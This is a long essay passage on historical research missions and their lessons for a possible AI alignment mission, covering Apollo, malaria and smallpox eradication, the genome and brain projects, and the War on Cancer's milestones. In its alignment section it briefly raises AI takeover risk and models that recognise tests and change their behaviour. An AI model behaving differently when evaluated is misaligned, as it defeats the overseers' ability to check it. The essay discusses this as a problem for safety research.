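NASA compared the competing plans on paper and then built one system. Seamans asked for urgent studies of two backups, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, but NASA never built rival Moon ships the way Groves built rival factories. It could choose early because engineers knew enough mechanics to calculate how much each plan's spacecraft would weigh and what rocket it would need. The deadline also helped, since direct ascent lost most of its supporters once everyone accepted that Nova would take too long. But the authority that makes a mission fast also let a few senior people dismiss the best idea for more than a year, and NASA recovered partly because one engineer was willing to annoy them.

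A clear goal didn't guarantee a result. The Soviet Union was also trying to land people on the Moon and planned to use the same method as the United States, but its N-1 rocket kept failing and it never got there.

Apollo cost about $25 billion. NASA's yearly budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion, or 4.4 percent of federal spending, in 1966, according to Kantor and Whalley (2023) in *Moonshot*. Very little of the money was for science. In 1965, private contractors employed 90 percent of the people working on NASA's programmes, and universities employed 1.7 percent. In a White House meeting he recorded in November 1962, President Kennedy told NASA's administrator that beating the Soviet Union to the Moon came first and that he was "not that interested in space". The only professional scientist who has walked on the Moon, the geologist Harrison Schmitt, went on the last flight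 there.

### Effects beyond the goal

People who call for a new Manhattan Project or Apollo often expect it to also benefit the wider economy. Economists have tested this for the wartime research effort and the space race, and their results differ.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran most of America's civilian research for the Second World War. Using data on every invention the office paid for, they compared later activity in the places and technologies it funded more heavily with activity in those it funded less. The money helped create clusters of inventors and firms working on the same technology. The clusters later produced more patents, new high-tech companies and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s, long after the office had closed. Gross and Sampat think the clusters kept growing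 because inventors and firms gain from being near others in their field.

This is good evidence that a burst of directed research can have lasting benefits, but it's weaker evidence for a single mission. Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* notes that people usually invoke the Manhattan Project when they should be thinking of the office, which started the work on fission along with dozens of other programmes, including radar and penicillin. All the programmes were meant to help win the war, but each had its own test of success. In the terms used here, the office ran a portfolio that contained some missions.

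Kantor and Whalley had a harder problem with the space race, because NASA gave contracts to places that were already good at the relevant technology and might have grown anyway. To get around this, they used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to identify the technologies a country needed to get into space. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find the industries in each county that had already specialised in those technologies for other reasons. Using data for large urban counties from 1947 to 1992, they compared the growth of these industries with that of others, before and after the race began.

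The favoured industries grew by about 35 to 50 percent in employment, capital and output, according to Kantor in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But they did not become noticeably more productive, and neither other industries in the same county nor neighbouring counties benefited. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to local output in the published paper (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), down from $1.60 in the 2023 working paper, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Florida State University's *FSU Researcher Provides New Insight Into Economic Outcomes* compares the 30 cents with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. Neither version of the paper found technological spillovers. The working paper adds that the true spillovers could be larger, because the data leave out universities, NASA's own laboratories, other countries and everything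 except manufacturing.

Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas". The wartime office, by contrast, worked on electronics and medicine, where there was a lot left to discover and plenty of civilian demand. That may explain the difference, but the two studies also measure different things, and we can't observe what the money would have achieved if it had been spent on something else in the 1960s. Whalley concludes that we should judge a mission by the value of completing it. This seems right for alignment. Preventing an AI takeover would justify a mission even if it did little for productivity, and extra jobs in machine learning would not make up for failing to prevent one.

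### Where the ideas came from

If missions mostly speed up existing ideas, someone must have the ideas first. In the 1960s, two American agencies studied how much research done without a particular use in mind contributed to useful technology, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense studied 20 weapons systems and identified about 700 research "events" that had made them better than the systems they replaced. It classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Nearly all of the science had been aimed at a practical need, and only 0.3 percent of the events came from undirected research. Based on these figures, the department had little reason to fund such research.

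The National Science Foundation, which funds curiosity-driven research, then commissioned TRACES, a study of the history of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video recorder. TRACES attributed about 70 percent of roughly 340 key events to research with no mission.

The two studies reached different results mainly because they looked back over different lengths of time. Hindsight covered about 20 years, and because it compared each weapon with its predecessor, it left out any science that both relied on. TRACES went back 50 years or more in places, and found that undirected research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, largely outside Hindsight's window. Neither study is very good evidence about how to divide a budget. Each sponsor got the answer that suited it, the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as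 an event, and counting events gives a minor improvement the same weight as a great discovery.

The Manhattan Project took three years because it followed decades of research into the atom. Almost all the work on the bomb from 1942 onward was directed at building it, but most of the physicists who had studied the atom since 1900 had no weapon in mind.

### Why the same methods fail elsewhere

The economist Richard Nelson contributed to both sides of this debate. In 1959 he used the development of the atomic bomb to show why a project should pursue rival designs in parallel when time is short and nobody knows enough to choose between them. By 1977, when he published *The Moon and the Ghetto*, Apollo had led Americans to ask why a country that could put a man on the Moon couldn't fix the schools, crime and poverty of its inner cities.

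Nelson answered that the Moon landing and the ghetto were different kinds of problem. NASA could land on the Moon without getting millions of people to change how they lived, and its success left hardly anyone worse off. In the ghetto, people disagreed about what they wanted and who should pay for it, and many separate organizations had to cooperate. Even where people agreed, they often didn't know what to do. Everyone wanted poor children to learn to read, but no laboratory could develop a method and hand it to every school. Nelson put more weight on this lack of know-how in later work. A teaching method may succeed in one classroom and fail in another at the same school, whereas a vaccine that works in one city will usually work in others.

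Problems sometimes change from one kind to the other. For decades the fight against polio consisted of quarantines, nursing and iron lungs. After researchers learned to grow the virus in the laboratory, they could make a vaccine, and a trial in 1954 could show whether it worked. So a hard social problem may still turn out to have a technical solution, though Nelson's argument suggests that announcing a mission won't create one.

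These cases point to three conditions: people knew the basic science before the mission began, one customer decided what counted as success, and a test could clearly show whether the result worked, as with a bomb that either explodes or doesn't. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) gives a similar list and adds an unusual concentration of experts, nearly unlimited money and fear of a Nazi bomb. It is about building advanced AI, not aligning it, but most of the comparison applies to alignment too. The Human Genome Project and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, met the three conditions fairly well.

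### Does alignment meet the conditions?

Van Merwijk imagined what an alignment mission would look like. In this scenario, AI scientists realise late that someone will soon build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, and that it will probably end in catastrophe unless somebody learns how to make it safe. A government or another sponsor provides tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and dozens of the best scientists join. Van Merwijk uses the scenario to reason backwards to what the scientists would need on the first day, without arguing that it is likely or desirable.

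Scientists working on a single alignment mission would need two things that van Merwijk thought were missing in 2022. The first was a shared understanding of the danger, precise enough that leading scientists would want to work on it and would agree on what they were trying to prevent. The second was a fairly small set of concepts and tools that added up to a rough plan for building an aligned system. Without that plan, van Merwijk doubted that even 40 excellent, well-funded scientists could solve the problem in a few years, because conceptual work is hard to divide. Forty people can each test a different barrier material, but it is much less clear that they would find a key idea forty times faster than one person.

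Readers of the essay compared this with what physicists knew in 1942. One reduced the uranium bomb to two unknowns: the mass of uranium-235 a bomb needs, *M*, and the amount the plants can separate per year, *r*. The first bomb then takes about *M*/*r* years. With a tenfold uncertainty about *M*, the job might take one year or ten, but everyone knows what to measure and that the plants will eventually separate enough. Alignment has no such formula. Another reader listed what would have to come first. Researchers would need tools for finding the parts of an AI that do its deliberate thinking, so that people could check whether it expects its own release to end in disaster. They would then need to work out how an AI's internal symbols refer to things in the world, how it can learn what people value, and how to combine different people's values. The items on this list are mostly names of open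 problems. Groves's scientists had open problems too, but they could usually say what kind of answer they were looking for.

The first of van Merwijk's two shortages has eased since 2022, when the broad agreement behind the Singapore document would have been hard to imagine. The second has eased less. Leike's plan to have each generation of AI align the next is a plan of sorts, but it is partly meant to get AI systems to find the concepts people haven't found.

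The history of the bomb also shows that a mission can succeed before the science is complete. Scientists at Los Alamos knew the physics of fission well, but Gillier and Lenfle report in *Experimenting in the Unknown* that those working on implosion lacked theoretical knowledge, suitable instruments and an established organisation for this kind of work. They made implosion work about a year after Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory. If alignment is more like implosion than like the Moon landing, a lack of theory is a reason to expect delays but not a decisive argument against a mission.

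Alignment fits the condition of a single customer less well. The Army wanted a bomb and NASA answered to the president, but nobody has that position in alignment, where a system can meet one of the three standards of Jha and colleagues and fail another. A government that chose one standard and paid for the work would be a single customer, but it would not necessarily have Groves's power. Rival companies employ the people with the relevant skills, and a director who couldn't move them from a failing method to a promising one would lose the advantage that Lenfle considers most important. It's also unclear whether alignment methods would fit together as the enrichment plants did. Engineers at the Oak Ridge plants could measure each plant's contribution by the percentage of uranium-235, but developers who train, monitor and audit a model in sequence have no common measure of what each stage adds.

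Martin and Halina point out that after the test in New Mexico everyone on the project knew they had succeeded, though they add that the success was only in making a device. Some physicists in Chicago had urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without a demonstration and had warned of an arms race, and the project had no good way to deal with either concern. A conclusive technical test of an AI system would leave similar questions open, but alignment researchers don't even have such a test.

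The trouble with plutonium in 1944 is the closest parallel to their fear that today's methods will fail on stronger models. A small sample made one way had behaved well, but material from the process the project would depend on behaved differently. Los Alamos found out in time because its scientists could measure how often the atoms split, and the result was the same whoever was watching. They could also set off test charges without plutonium, see how unevenly the metal collapsed, change the design and try again the next week. This let them manage without a complete theory, which suggests that quick, reliable feedback mattered more to the mission than how much anyone knew at the start. Researchers lose that feedback if a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Better tools for looking inside models might restore some of it, and research on those tools is among the work that van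 Merwijk's scientists would most need to finish before their mission began.

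## What missions neglected

If an alignment mission began before those tools were ready, its leaders would have to keep developing them while working towards the goal. They might decide not to, because people with a deadline tend to cut work that doesn't visibly advance their goal. Leaders of past missions have cut research for this reason, and in the fight against malaria they cut research that they turned out to need.

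Every choice of priorities crowds out other work. This is a mistake if the neglected work was worth more than the mission's last unit of effort. Suppose 1,000 researchers join a mission, and the last 50 bring its success forward by a month. If those 50 would have done something more valuable in their old jobs, the mission is too large, however valuable its goal. Crowding out is also a mistake if the mission needed the neglected work. This second mistake is easier to establish, because somebody usually has to restart the work later, whereas nobody can observe what the 50 researchers would have discovered.

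### Malaria

In 1955 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved a campaign to eradicate malaria. Mosquitoes spread the disease, and the insecticide DDT kills those that rest on indoor walls. One or two sprayings a year were enough, while an earlier insecticide had needed weekly spraying. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that national programmes had shown that spraying could stop transmission and that malaria did not necessarily return afterwards. Scientists had found DDT-resistant mosquitoes in Greece in 1951, and supporters of the campaign treated this as a reason to hurry, before their best insecticide stopped working.

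The campaign's planners assumed they already knew all they needed to. Donald Henderson, in *Eradication*, recalls that they considered research unnecessary and "effectively suspended" it from the launch. Their manual prescribed identical job descriptions in every country and even the charts each office had to hang on its walls. They gave up older measures such as draining marshes. At first they thought even antimalarial drugs were unnecessary, though the campaign came to depend on one, chloroquine, to treat the cases it found. International money went only to countries that accepted both the goal and the method. Over 15 years the campaign accounted for more than a third of WHO's spending.

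The eradication campaign also changed what malaria experts did. They had been field scientists who worked out what would suit each place, but now they had to manage an enormous spraying operation. WHO preferred to train new, young staff because the older experts kept trying to adapt the plan to local conditions. Malaria appeared to be about to disappear, so there seemed little need to train more scientists to study it. Nájera and colleagues quote the malaria researcher Ian McGregor, who wrote that support for research shrank throughout the world and that "it took 10 years and a war to halt this tragic trend". The war was in Vietnam, where the US Army needed new drugs.

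Doctors in Venezuela and Thailand reported in the late 1950s that chloroquine was failing against malaria, and scientists confirmed resistance in 1960. The campaign's leaders gave this little weight because they still expected spraying to end transmission. By the mid-1960s, evidence from southern Mexico had confirmed that some mosquitoes were avoiding the insecticide. Breman, de Quadros and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*, conclude that without a strong research programme the campaign could not respond adequately to resistance in either the mosquitoes or the parasite.

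No one knew how to organise a search for the last malaria cases, either. Sri Lanka had been a model for training malaria experts, but its surveillance system did not respond to four years of worsening figures, and a serious epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969. In 1969 WHO's members accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria in the near future and should go back to controlling it.

This is a clear case of a mission stopping research it needed, though the research might not have saved the campaign. Nobody in 1955 knew how to eliminate malaria in tropical Africa. *Malaria eradication in Mexico* reports that the region had 90 percent of the world's cases, but the "global" campaign left out most of it. Scientists have since developed better tools, and malaria is still there. More research would probably have shown sooner that the goal was out of reach. Henderson thinks that large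 pilot projects in the hardest areas would have stopped the campaign from starting at all.

That might have been a loss too, since the campaign had considerable success in 25 countries, according to *The Global Health System*. But most of the places it cleared already had good control programmes. Elsewhere, it lacked a second method to use when the first stopped working, and people who could have devised one. An alignment mission that relied on one training method would be in the same position if that method failed on a stronger model.

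### Smallpox

WHO began an intensified campaign against smallpox in January 1967, when the malaria campaign was already in trouble. Like the malaria campaign, it had a single goal, which WHO aimed to reach in ten years. At the time, 10 to 15 million people in 31 countries were catching smallpox each year. The last natural outbreak came 10 years, 9 months and 26 days after the campaign began, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in WHO's history of the campaign.

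Smallpox was a much easier target than malaria. Almost anyone could recognise the rash, people without symptoms did not pass on the virus, and no animal carried it. One infection gave lifelong immunity. The vaccine survived tropical heat, and one dose gave long protection. People can carry malaria without feeling ill, a single infection doesn't make them immune, and one species of the parasite can lie dormant in the liver for years.

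But Henderson, who directed the smallpox campaign, had also learned from the malaria campaign's mistakes. WHO's senior officials told him the tools were ready and he only needed better management, but he encouraged research anyway. Field studies showed that smallpox spread more slowly than most people had thought, so teams could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. This worked where mass vaccination had left pockets of disease. Other studies showed that the vaccine protected people for longer than the textbooks said and that there was no animal reservoir. When WHO began testing vaccine from different producers, fewer than 10 percent of samples were good enough. By 1976, 96 percent of batches were (Cohen, 2019, *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*).

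The campaign also let each country run its own programme. Cohen quotes William Foege, who helped develop the outbreak strategy, describing "20 programmes trying different things to more quickly discover truth". The countries could use different methods while sharing the same goal and the same test for reaching it, zero cases.

Henderson believes that eradication would have been highly unlikely without the research, but he is not a neutral judge. Comparing the two campaigns can't show how much research mattered either, because the diseases differ too much. The change of strategy is better evidence. WHO originally planned to vaccinate at least 80 percent of each country's population, but transmission sometimes continued even where coverage was high.

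Malaria eradication also made it harder to fight smallpox. Cohen reports that UNICEF put its earlier commitments to malaria first, and that Ethiopia's government had no interest in smallpox because of competing priorities, including malaria. The malaria campaign's failure then put donors off eradication altogether. In the first seven years of the smallpox campaign, cash donations to WHO totaled $79,500.

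Eradicating smallpox cost about $300 million in all, and the affected countries paid two-thirds of it. The United States alone had put nearly $1 billion into malaria eradication. So moving some of the malaria money to smallpox in the early 1960s would almost certainly have done more good, though this was harder to see before either campaign had ended.

Smallpox workers also had narrow instructions. In Bangladesh they arrived during a cholera epidemic with nothing to offer against cholera, which frustrated the people they had come to vaccinate. But because the campaign worked through ordinary health services, it left behind trained staff who later gave other vaccines.

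### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to determine the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical letters in human DNA within 15 years. Some biologists objected that it would take money from ordinary research grants. The project cost about $3 billion over 13 years, or about $230 million a year. If the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for all of it, the yearly cost would have been about 3 percent of NIH's 1990 budget. That budget more than tripled by 2003, so the project can't have taken much from other biologists.

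The Human Genome Project's completion target changed several times. In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, to sequence the genome faster with private money. The public project's leaders moved their completion date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to release a rough version first. President Clinton announced that version at the White House in June 2000, with both teams present.

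| Date | What scientists called the sequence | What they had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Draft | About 90% of the gene-rich regions | About 150,000 gaps, and most of the repetitive regions |
| April 2003 | Finished | About 99% of the gene-rich regions | Fewer than 400 gaps, but still about 8% of the whole genome |
| March 2022 | Complete | Every letter of one genome | The Y chromosome, which that genome lacked and other work supplied in 2023 |

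When scientists called the human genome sequence "finished" in 2003 with 8 percent missing, they had published their standard and said what it left out. The missing parts were mostly long repeats. Machines of the time read a few hundred letters at once, so nobody could tell where each piece belonged. The 2022 team had machines that read many thousands. Stopping in 2003 was a sensible use of money, since most biologists could work with the sequence they had and the rest would have needed technology that did not exist.

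Sequencing also became far cheaper. The American genome institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, about $7 million in late 2007 and about $500 in 2022. The steepest fall came after the project had ended, when companies replaced the method it had used. From 2004 the institute paid many rival groups to develop cheaper methods, so those methods came from something closer to a portfolio. They still benefited from the mission, because a machine that reads short pieces of DNA is much more useful when there is a finished sequence to match them against.

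The promised medical benefits were slower to arrive. Nature (2010) recalled hopes of more accurate diagnosis and personalized treatment and commented, "That hasn't happened, of course, at least not yet." This may be partly because scientists kept studying the proteins they already knew. In 2011 Aled Edwards and colleagues reported in Nature that more than 75 percent of research on human proteins still dealt with the 10 percent known before the genome was mapped, although geneticists had linked many of the other proteins to disease. According to BioWorld's *Risk-averse funding, lack of tools slow research progress*, Edwards's group suggested that the causes included cautious funders and reviewers and a shortage of research tools such as antibodies.

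In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that a few of a gene's chemical, physical and biological properties largely explained how much attention it received. When they added what was known about similar genes in laboratory organisms, they could predict the number of papers about a human gene, the year of the first one and the gene's NIH funding. How important a gene was to medicine could be quite different from how convenient it was for the people who first studied it.

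The genome project probably didn't cause this neglect. Researchers already favoured certain genes before it finished, and they did so again when COVID-19 appeared. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that early work on the disease passed over genes that genome-wide experiments had identified if few people had studied them before. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, neglected genes often turn up in the results of such experiments, so the neglect isn't explained by scientists not knowing the genes exist. Scientists leave them out when they summarise and write up the findings.

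So the project failed to change an existing habit. Its goal was to produce a sequence, which didn't require changing that habit. But many of its supporters wanted better medicine, which also required tools for studying thousands of unfamiliar proteins. Edwards told The Scientist, in *The protein bias*, that nobody has a commercial reason to make a tool for an unstudied protein, and that scientists struggle to justify making one because they can't yet show that the protein matters. He wanted funders to set aside money for making these tools.

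This complicates the case for letting researchers choose their own topics. Thousands of biologists on many separate grants concentrated on the same few genes, though nobody directed them to. A funder who wants a real portfolio may have to pay people specifically to work on what others avoid.

### The Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that he could simulate the whole human brain on a supercomputer within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project for a programme worth up to €1 billion. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that the Commission wanted to help European industry catch up in computing, and that a jury with few neuroscientists made the choice.

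Many neuroscientists thought the simulation was premature. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, pointed out that it had no detailed map of the connections between neurons to build on and no biological hypothesis to test. They had hoped that the project's experiments would supply some of what was missing. But in 2014 the three-person executive committee, which included Markram, planned to drop the part of the project that studied cognition (processes such as thinking and decision-making). All 18 of that part's lead investigators resigned.

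On 7 July 2014, 154 scientists published an open letter to the Commission threatening to boycott the project. The letter eventually gathered more than 800 signatures. The scientists wanted the Commission to reform the project or redirect its money, perhaps to grants for projects that neuroscientists proposed themselves, as Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* reported. Markram said in BBC News' *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project* that cognition was still "a crucial part of this whole thing" and compared the protest to early criticism of the genome project. Frégnac and Laurent rejected the comparison because the genome project had well-defined goals and its difficulties were mostly technological.

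A mediation committee of 27 scientists investigated the dispute, and all but two members sided with the critics on almost every point. They found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, some of which went to their own work. They also called the project "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole brain, as quoted in PsyPost's *After years of conflict, huge project could help scientists decipher the brain*. In February 2015 the project's board voted to disband the executive committee. The new management restored the work on cognition and focused more on software and data for other neuroscientists.

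The Human Brain Project corrected its mistake much faster than the malaria campaign did, partly because it needed its critics' cooperation. It depended on outside laboratories for data and about half of its planned budget, so a boycott could have left its databases empty. The older malaria experts had no such power over WHO, which could train replacements.

The project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It had produced an atlas with detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, and a shared collection of data and tools called EBRAINS. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* also describes a trial with 356 patients in 11 French hospitals to test whether computer models of individual brains can make epilepsy surgery more successful. Frégnac, by then a member of the project, was disappointed: "I don't see the brain; I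 see bits of the brain."

The official evaluation was far more favourable. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) describe the project's specific objective as building a digital infrastructure for neuroscientists, which it did. They report that it exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions that used or contributed to EBRAINS. These results are useful, but the project looks successful partly because the evaluators judged it by the goal it ended with.

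### Would the money have gone to research anyway?

Defenders of missions can reply that the crowding-out argument assumes a fixed budget. Politicians who would never vote for more neuroscience grants may pay to build a brain. Thomas Insel, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health, said that members of Congress "always want to know what the new idea is". The organisers of the American BRAIN Initiative, announced in 2013, took advantage of this by presenting it as a great national project. They then spent a year asking neuroscientists what it should do and gave the money to many competing teams.

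The Human Brain Project partly supports this defence. Markram said its core funding came from information technology: "The money doesn't even come from neuroscience." If it had lost the Commission's competition, another finalist would have received that money. But Zachary Mainen, who helped organise the open letter, replied that the project expected another €50 million a year for partner projects, mostly from national science budgets. The project eventually received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU. The remaining third may have displaced other research. Frégnac and Laurent think the project also spurred the United States and China to start their own brain programmes. If so, it raised money for neuroscience beyond its own budget. Insel gives other reasons for the American programme, including the cost of mental illness and exciting new techniques.

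The defence that missions bring in new money fits Apollo well, since it was funded because of the race with the Soviet Union. The War on Cancer also brought in new money. Smallpox eradication doesn't fit, because the affected countries spent little more on it than they had on controlling the disease. They succeeded mainly by making better use of existing staff.

Malaria shows both the strength of the defence and its main weakness. Eradication attracted far more money than control ever had, but donors lost interest when the goal became unrealistic. The United States had provided more than 85 percent of WHO's special malaria fund, but stopped contributing in 1963. From 1975 to 1994, foreign aid for malaria control came to less than $20 million a year, although the disease had resurged in several countries. A field that raises money by promising a solution may lose funding even for work still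 worth doing when the field doesn't deliver one.

New money also doesn't immediately produce new experts. Nájera and colleagues found that most national programmes had still not recovered, decades later, the problem-solving skills of the field scientists the malaria campaign had pushed aside. An alignment mission might well attract money that would not otherwise have gone to alignment. In its first years, though, it would have to hire many of its senior people from existing alignment teams, and the work they left behind could stop even if that work was still funded.

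## How milestones were set, gamed and revised

An alignment mission that took senior people from existing teams would have to justify doing so years before it reached its goal. Milestones would help its sponsors decide whether to keep funding it and its managers decide which methods to drop. When NASA's astronauts docked two spacecraft in 1966, the agency learned that its route to the Moon was feasible, three years before anyone landed there.

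A milestone is usually a proxy, measured because the real goal is harder to measure or comes too late. Governments pay for cancer research so that fewer people die of cancer. It takes decades to find out whether that is happening, so in the meantime officials count the patients who are alive five years after diagnosis. A proxy is useful only while it tracks the goal, and it can stop doing so once people start managing by it.

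### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." People more often quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, which appears in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's version is too strong. Docking was still a good measure after NASA made it a target, because it was a step in the Moon landing itself. Goodhart's warning is about things that have only been correlated in the past.

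Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which the connection fails. The simplest is noise. Suppose a funder gives each project a score *M*, which equals its true value *G* plus a random error. If *G* and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected value of a project with score *m* is

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(error)).

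If project quality and scoring error have equal variance, a project that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than the average project. A funder who picks the highest-scoring projects will therefore be disappointed, even if everyone is honest.

The connection between a measure and its purpose can also fail when it holds only in ordinary cases and someone pushes the measure to an extreme. Or people may change the measure in a way that doesn't serve the purpose. In a Lancaster University explainer, for example, policy-makers try to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings. People with their own aims may also manipulate the measure. This is gaming in the everyday sense, but a measure can mislead in the other three ways without anyone intending it.

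A dated milestone can therefore end in four ways. People may meet it and get what they wanted, meet its literal terms without getting what they wanted, miss it and drop it, or redefine it by changing the date, the starting point or the test. Redefining a milestone isn't always dishonest. For example, the genome scientists who called an incomplete sequence "finished" had published their definition of the word.

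### The War on Cancer

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an effort against cancer like the ones that had split the atom and put people on the Moon. In December he signed the National Cancer Act, which gave the National Cancer Institute more money and let its director send a budget request straight to the president. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence, but the Act set no such deadline. In a 1975 update, reprinted in The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021), the institute's director, Frank Rauscher, still described the aim as the "ultimate conquest of cancer", though nobody could say how close the country was to achieving it.

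The institute had already invested heavily in research on cancer viruses. Viruses cause cancer in chickens, mice and cats, and if they also caused most human cancers, a vaccine might prevent them. Congress began funding a special programme on cancer viruses in 1964, and by the early 1970s it took up about a tenth of the institute's budget. In 1974 a review committee under the biologist Norton Zinder criticised the programme for awarding contracts within a small circle. Scientists did not find a virus behind most human cancers, and the institute wound the programme down by the end of the decade.

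The bet failed at its original aim. But the study of animal tumour viruses led Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus to discover, in 1976, that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from the chicken's own normal cells. Biologists now explain much of cancer by damage to such genes. A manager who checked only for progress towards a vaccine would have missed the most important result in the field.

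#### Halving deaths by 2000

The National Cancer Institute adopted a measurable goal in the 1980s. Most people remember the version in a January 1984 headline from The Cancer Letter, *NCI Committed To 50 Percent Mortality Reduction By 2000*. The detailed plan, which The Cancer Letter printed in July 1985 in *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report*, was easier to meet. The institute promised to halve the death rate it *projected* for 2000, and it expected the rate to rise. If the rate was 100 and the institute projected 110, it could count a fall to 55 as success, whereas halving the existing rate would have required a fall to 50.

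The institute built this goal from smaller ones. It wanted to cut smoking among adults from about 34 percent to 15 percent, change the national diet and screen far more women for breast and cervical cancer. ACCC's *The Next Fifteen Years* adds that full use of existing treatments was supposed to lower the death rate by 10 to 15 percent, and new treatments by another 10 percent. The plan required a budget of about $2 billion a year by 1990, but Congress provided only about $1.6 billion that year.

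The death rate did not come close to halving by either definition. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem*, the rate peaked in 1991 and then fell by less than 1 percent a year for the rest of the decade. In 2000 it was about 6 percent below its 1984 level, and about 23 percent of adults still smoked. The share who smoked didn't fall below 15 percent until 2017.

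#### How survival can rise when nobody lives longer

The institute expressed its treatment targets for 2000 as five-year survival rates. It also had a short-term goal of raising the overall rate to 50 percent. Survival rates have a serious flaw as a measure of progress.

Imagine 100 people whose cancer will kill them at 70 whatever doctors do. Doctors find the tumours at 67, when symptoms appear, so the five-year survival rate, measured from diagnosis, is 0 percent. Then a new test finds the same tumours at 64, and the rate rises to 100 percent. All 100 people still die at 70, but they know about the disease for three years longer. Statisticians call this lead-time bias.

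Screening can also find growths that look like cancer under a microscope but would never have harmed anyone. Suppose doctors diagnose 1,000 patients with dangerous cancers, and 400 survive five years. If screening adds 1,000 patients with harmless growths, 1,400 of 2,000 survive. The five-year survival rate rises from 40 to 70 percent, even though the same 600 patients die.

Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, argued that harmless growths were distorting the American figures. In lung cancer screening trials, doctors found more cancers, found them earlier and reported much better survival, but overall mortality hardly changed. Bailar and Smith also examined a claim in congressional testimony that the country was about to reach 50 percent survival. The calculation left out nonwhite patients and adjusted for deaths expected from other causes. That adjustment is standard,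 but without it only about 40 percent of white patients diagnosed in 1978 had lived five years. The institute could have met its short-term goal without any fall in death rates.

#### Bailar and the critics

Bailar and Smith preferred to count deaths, adjusted for population growth and ageing. By this measure, cancer mortality rose 8.7 percent between 1962 and 1982. They concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer" and wanted money moved from treatment to prevention.

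Cancer doctors replied in the same journal that October, arguing that many people who died in 1982 had fallen ill in the early 1970s, before the new money could have had much effect, and that doctors had been slow to adopt better treatments for breast cancer. In one letter, they pointed out that death rates had fallen in every age group under 50. Others had argued that lung cancer, driven by smoking, distorted the total. Bailar and Smith had tested this. Leaving out lung cancer turned an 8 percent rise since 1950 into a 13 percent fall. But when they also left out stomach and cervical cancer, which had declined mostly for reasons other than treatment, almost no change remained.

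*Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) repeated the analysis with twelve more years of data and found that the cancer death rate in 1994 was 6 percent higher than in 1970. Deaths among children had roughly halved because of better treatment, but children accounted for only 1,699 of about 530,000 cancer deaths in 1993. The paper also showed that the result depended on how statisticians adjusted for age. Health officials had recently used the age distribution of 1940 or 1970, which gave more weight to younger people, whose death rates were falling.

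Bailar and Gornik expected cancer mortality to fall further because fewer people were smoking, and it did. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer statistics, 2026* puts the drop from 1991 to 2023 at 34 percent, which means about 4.8 million fewer deaths than if the rate had stayed at its peak. It attributes the drop to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The critics were therefore right that some benefits of treatment had yet to appear, while Bailar was right about the goal for 2000 and the importance of prevention.

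Their argument shows why choosing a milestone is hard. Deaths are closest to what the public cares about, but they reflect what doctors and smokers did many years earlier, so a manager can't use them to guide current work. Survival rates change within a few years but can rise for the wrong reasons. A sensible programme would track both and decide in advance which one counts as success.

#### The goals for 2015 and 2047

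In 2003 the National Cancer Institute's new director, Andrew von Eschenbach, set out to "eliminate the suffering and death" from cancer by 2015. He insisted that this was not a pipe dream in The Cancer Letter's *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003). *2015* (Miller, 2003), an interview that the institute published, calls it a "challenge goal", which suggests something less than a promise. But politicians took it seriously. In *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, he recounts that Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would take to get there five years sooner. The Cancer Letter reported that the Nobel laureate Paul Nurse objected to the goal, saying that scientists need to earn the public's trust and that the goal was losing them some of it. The institute stopped promoting the goal after von Eschenbach left.

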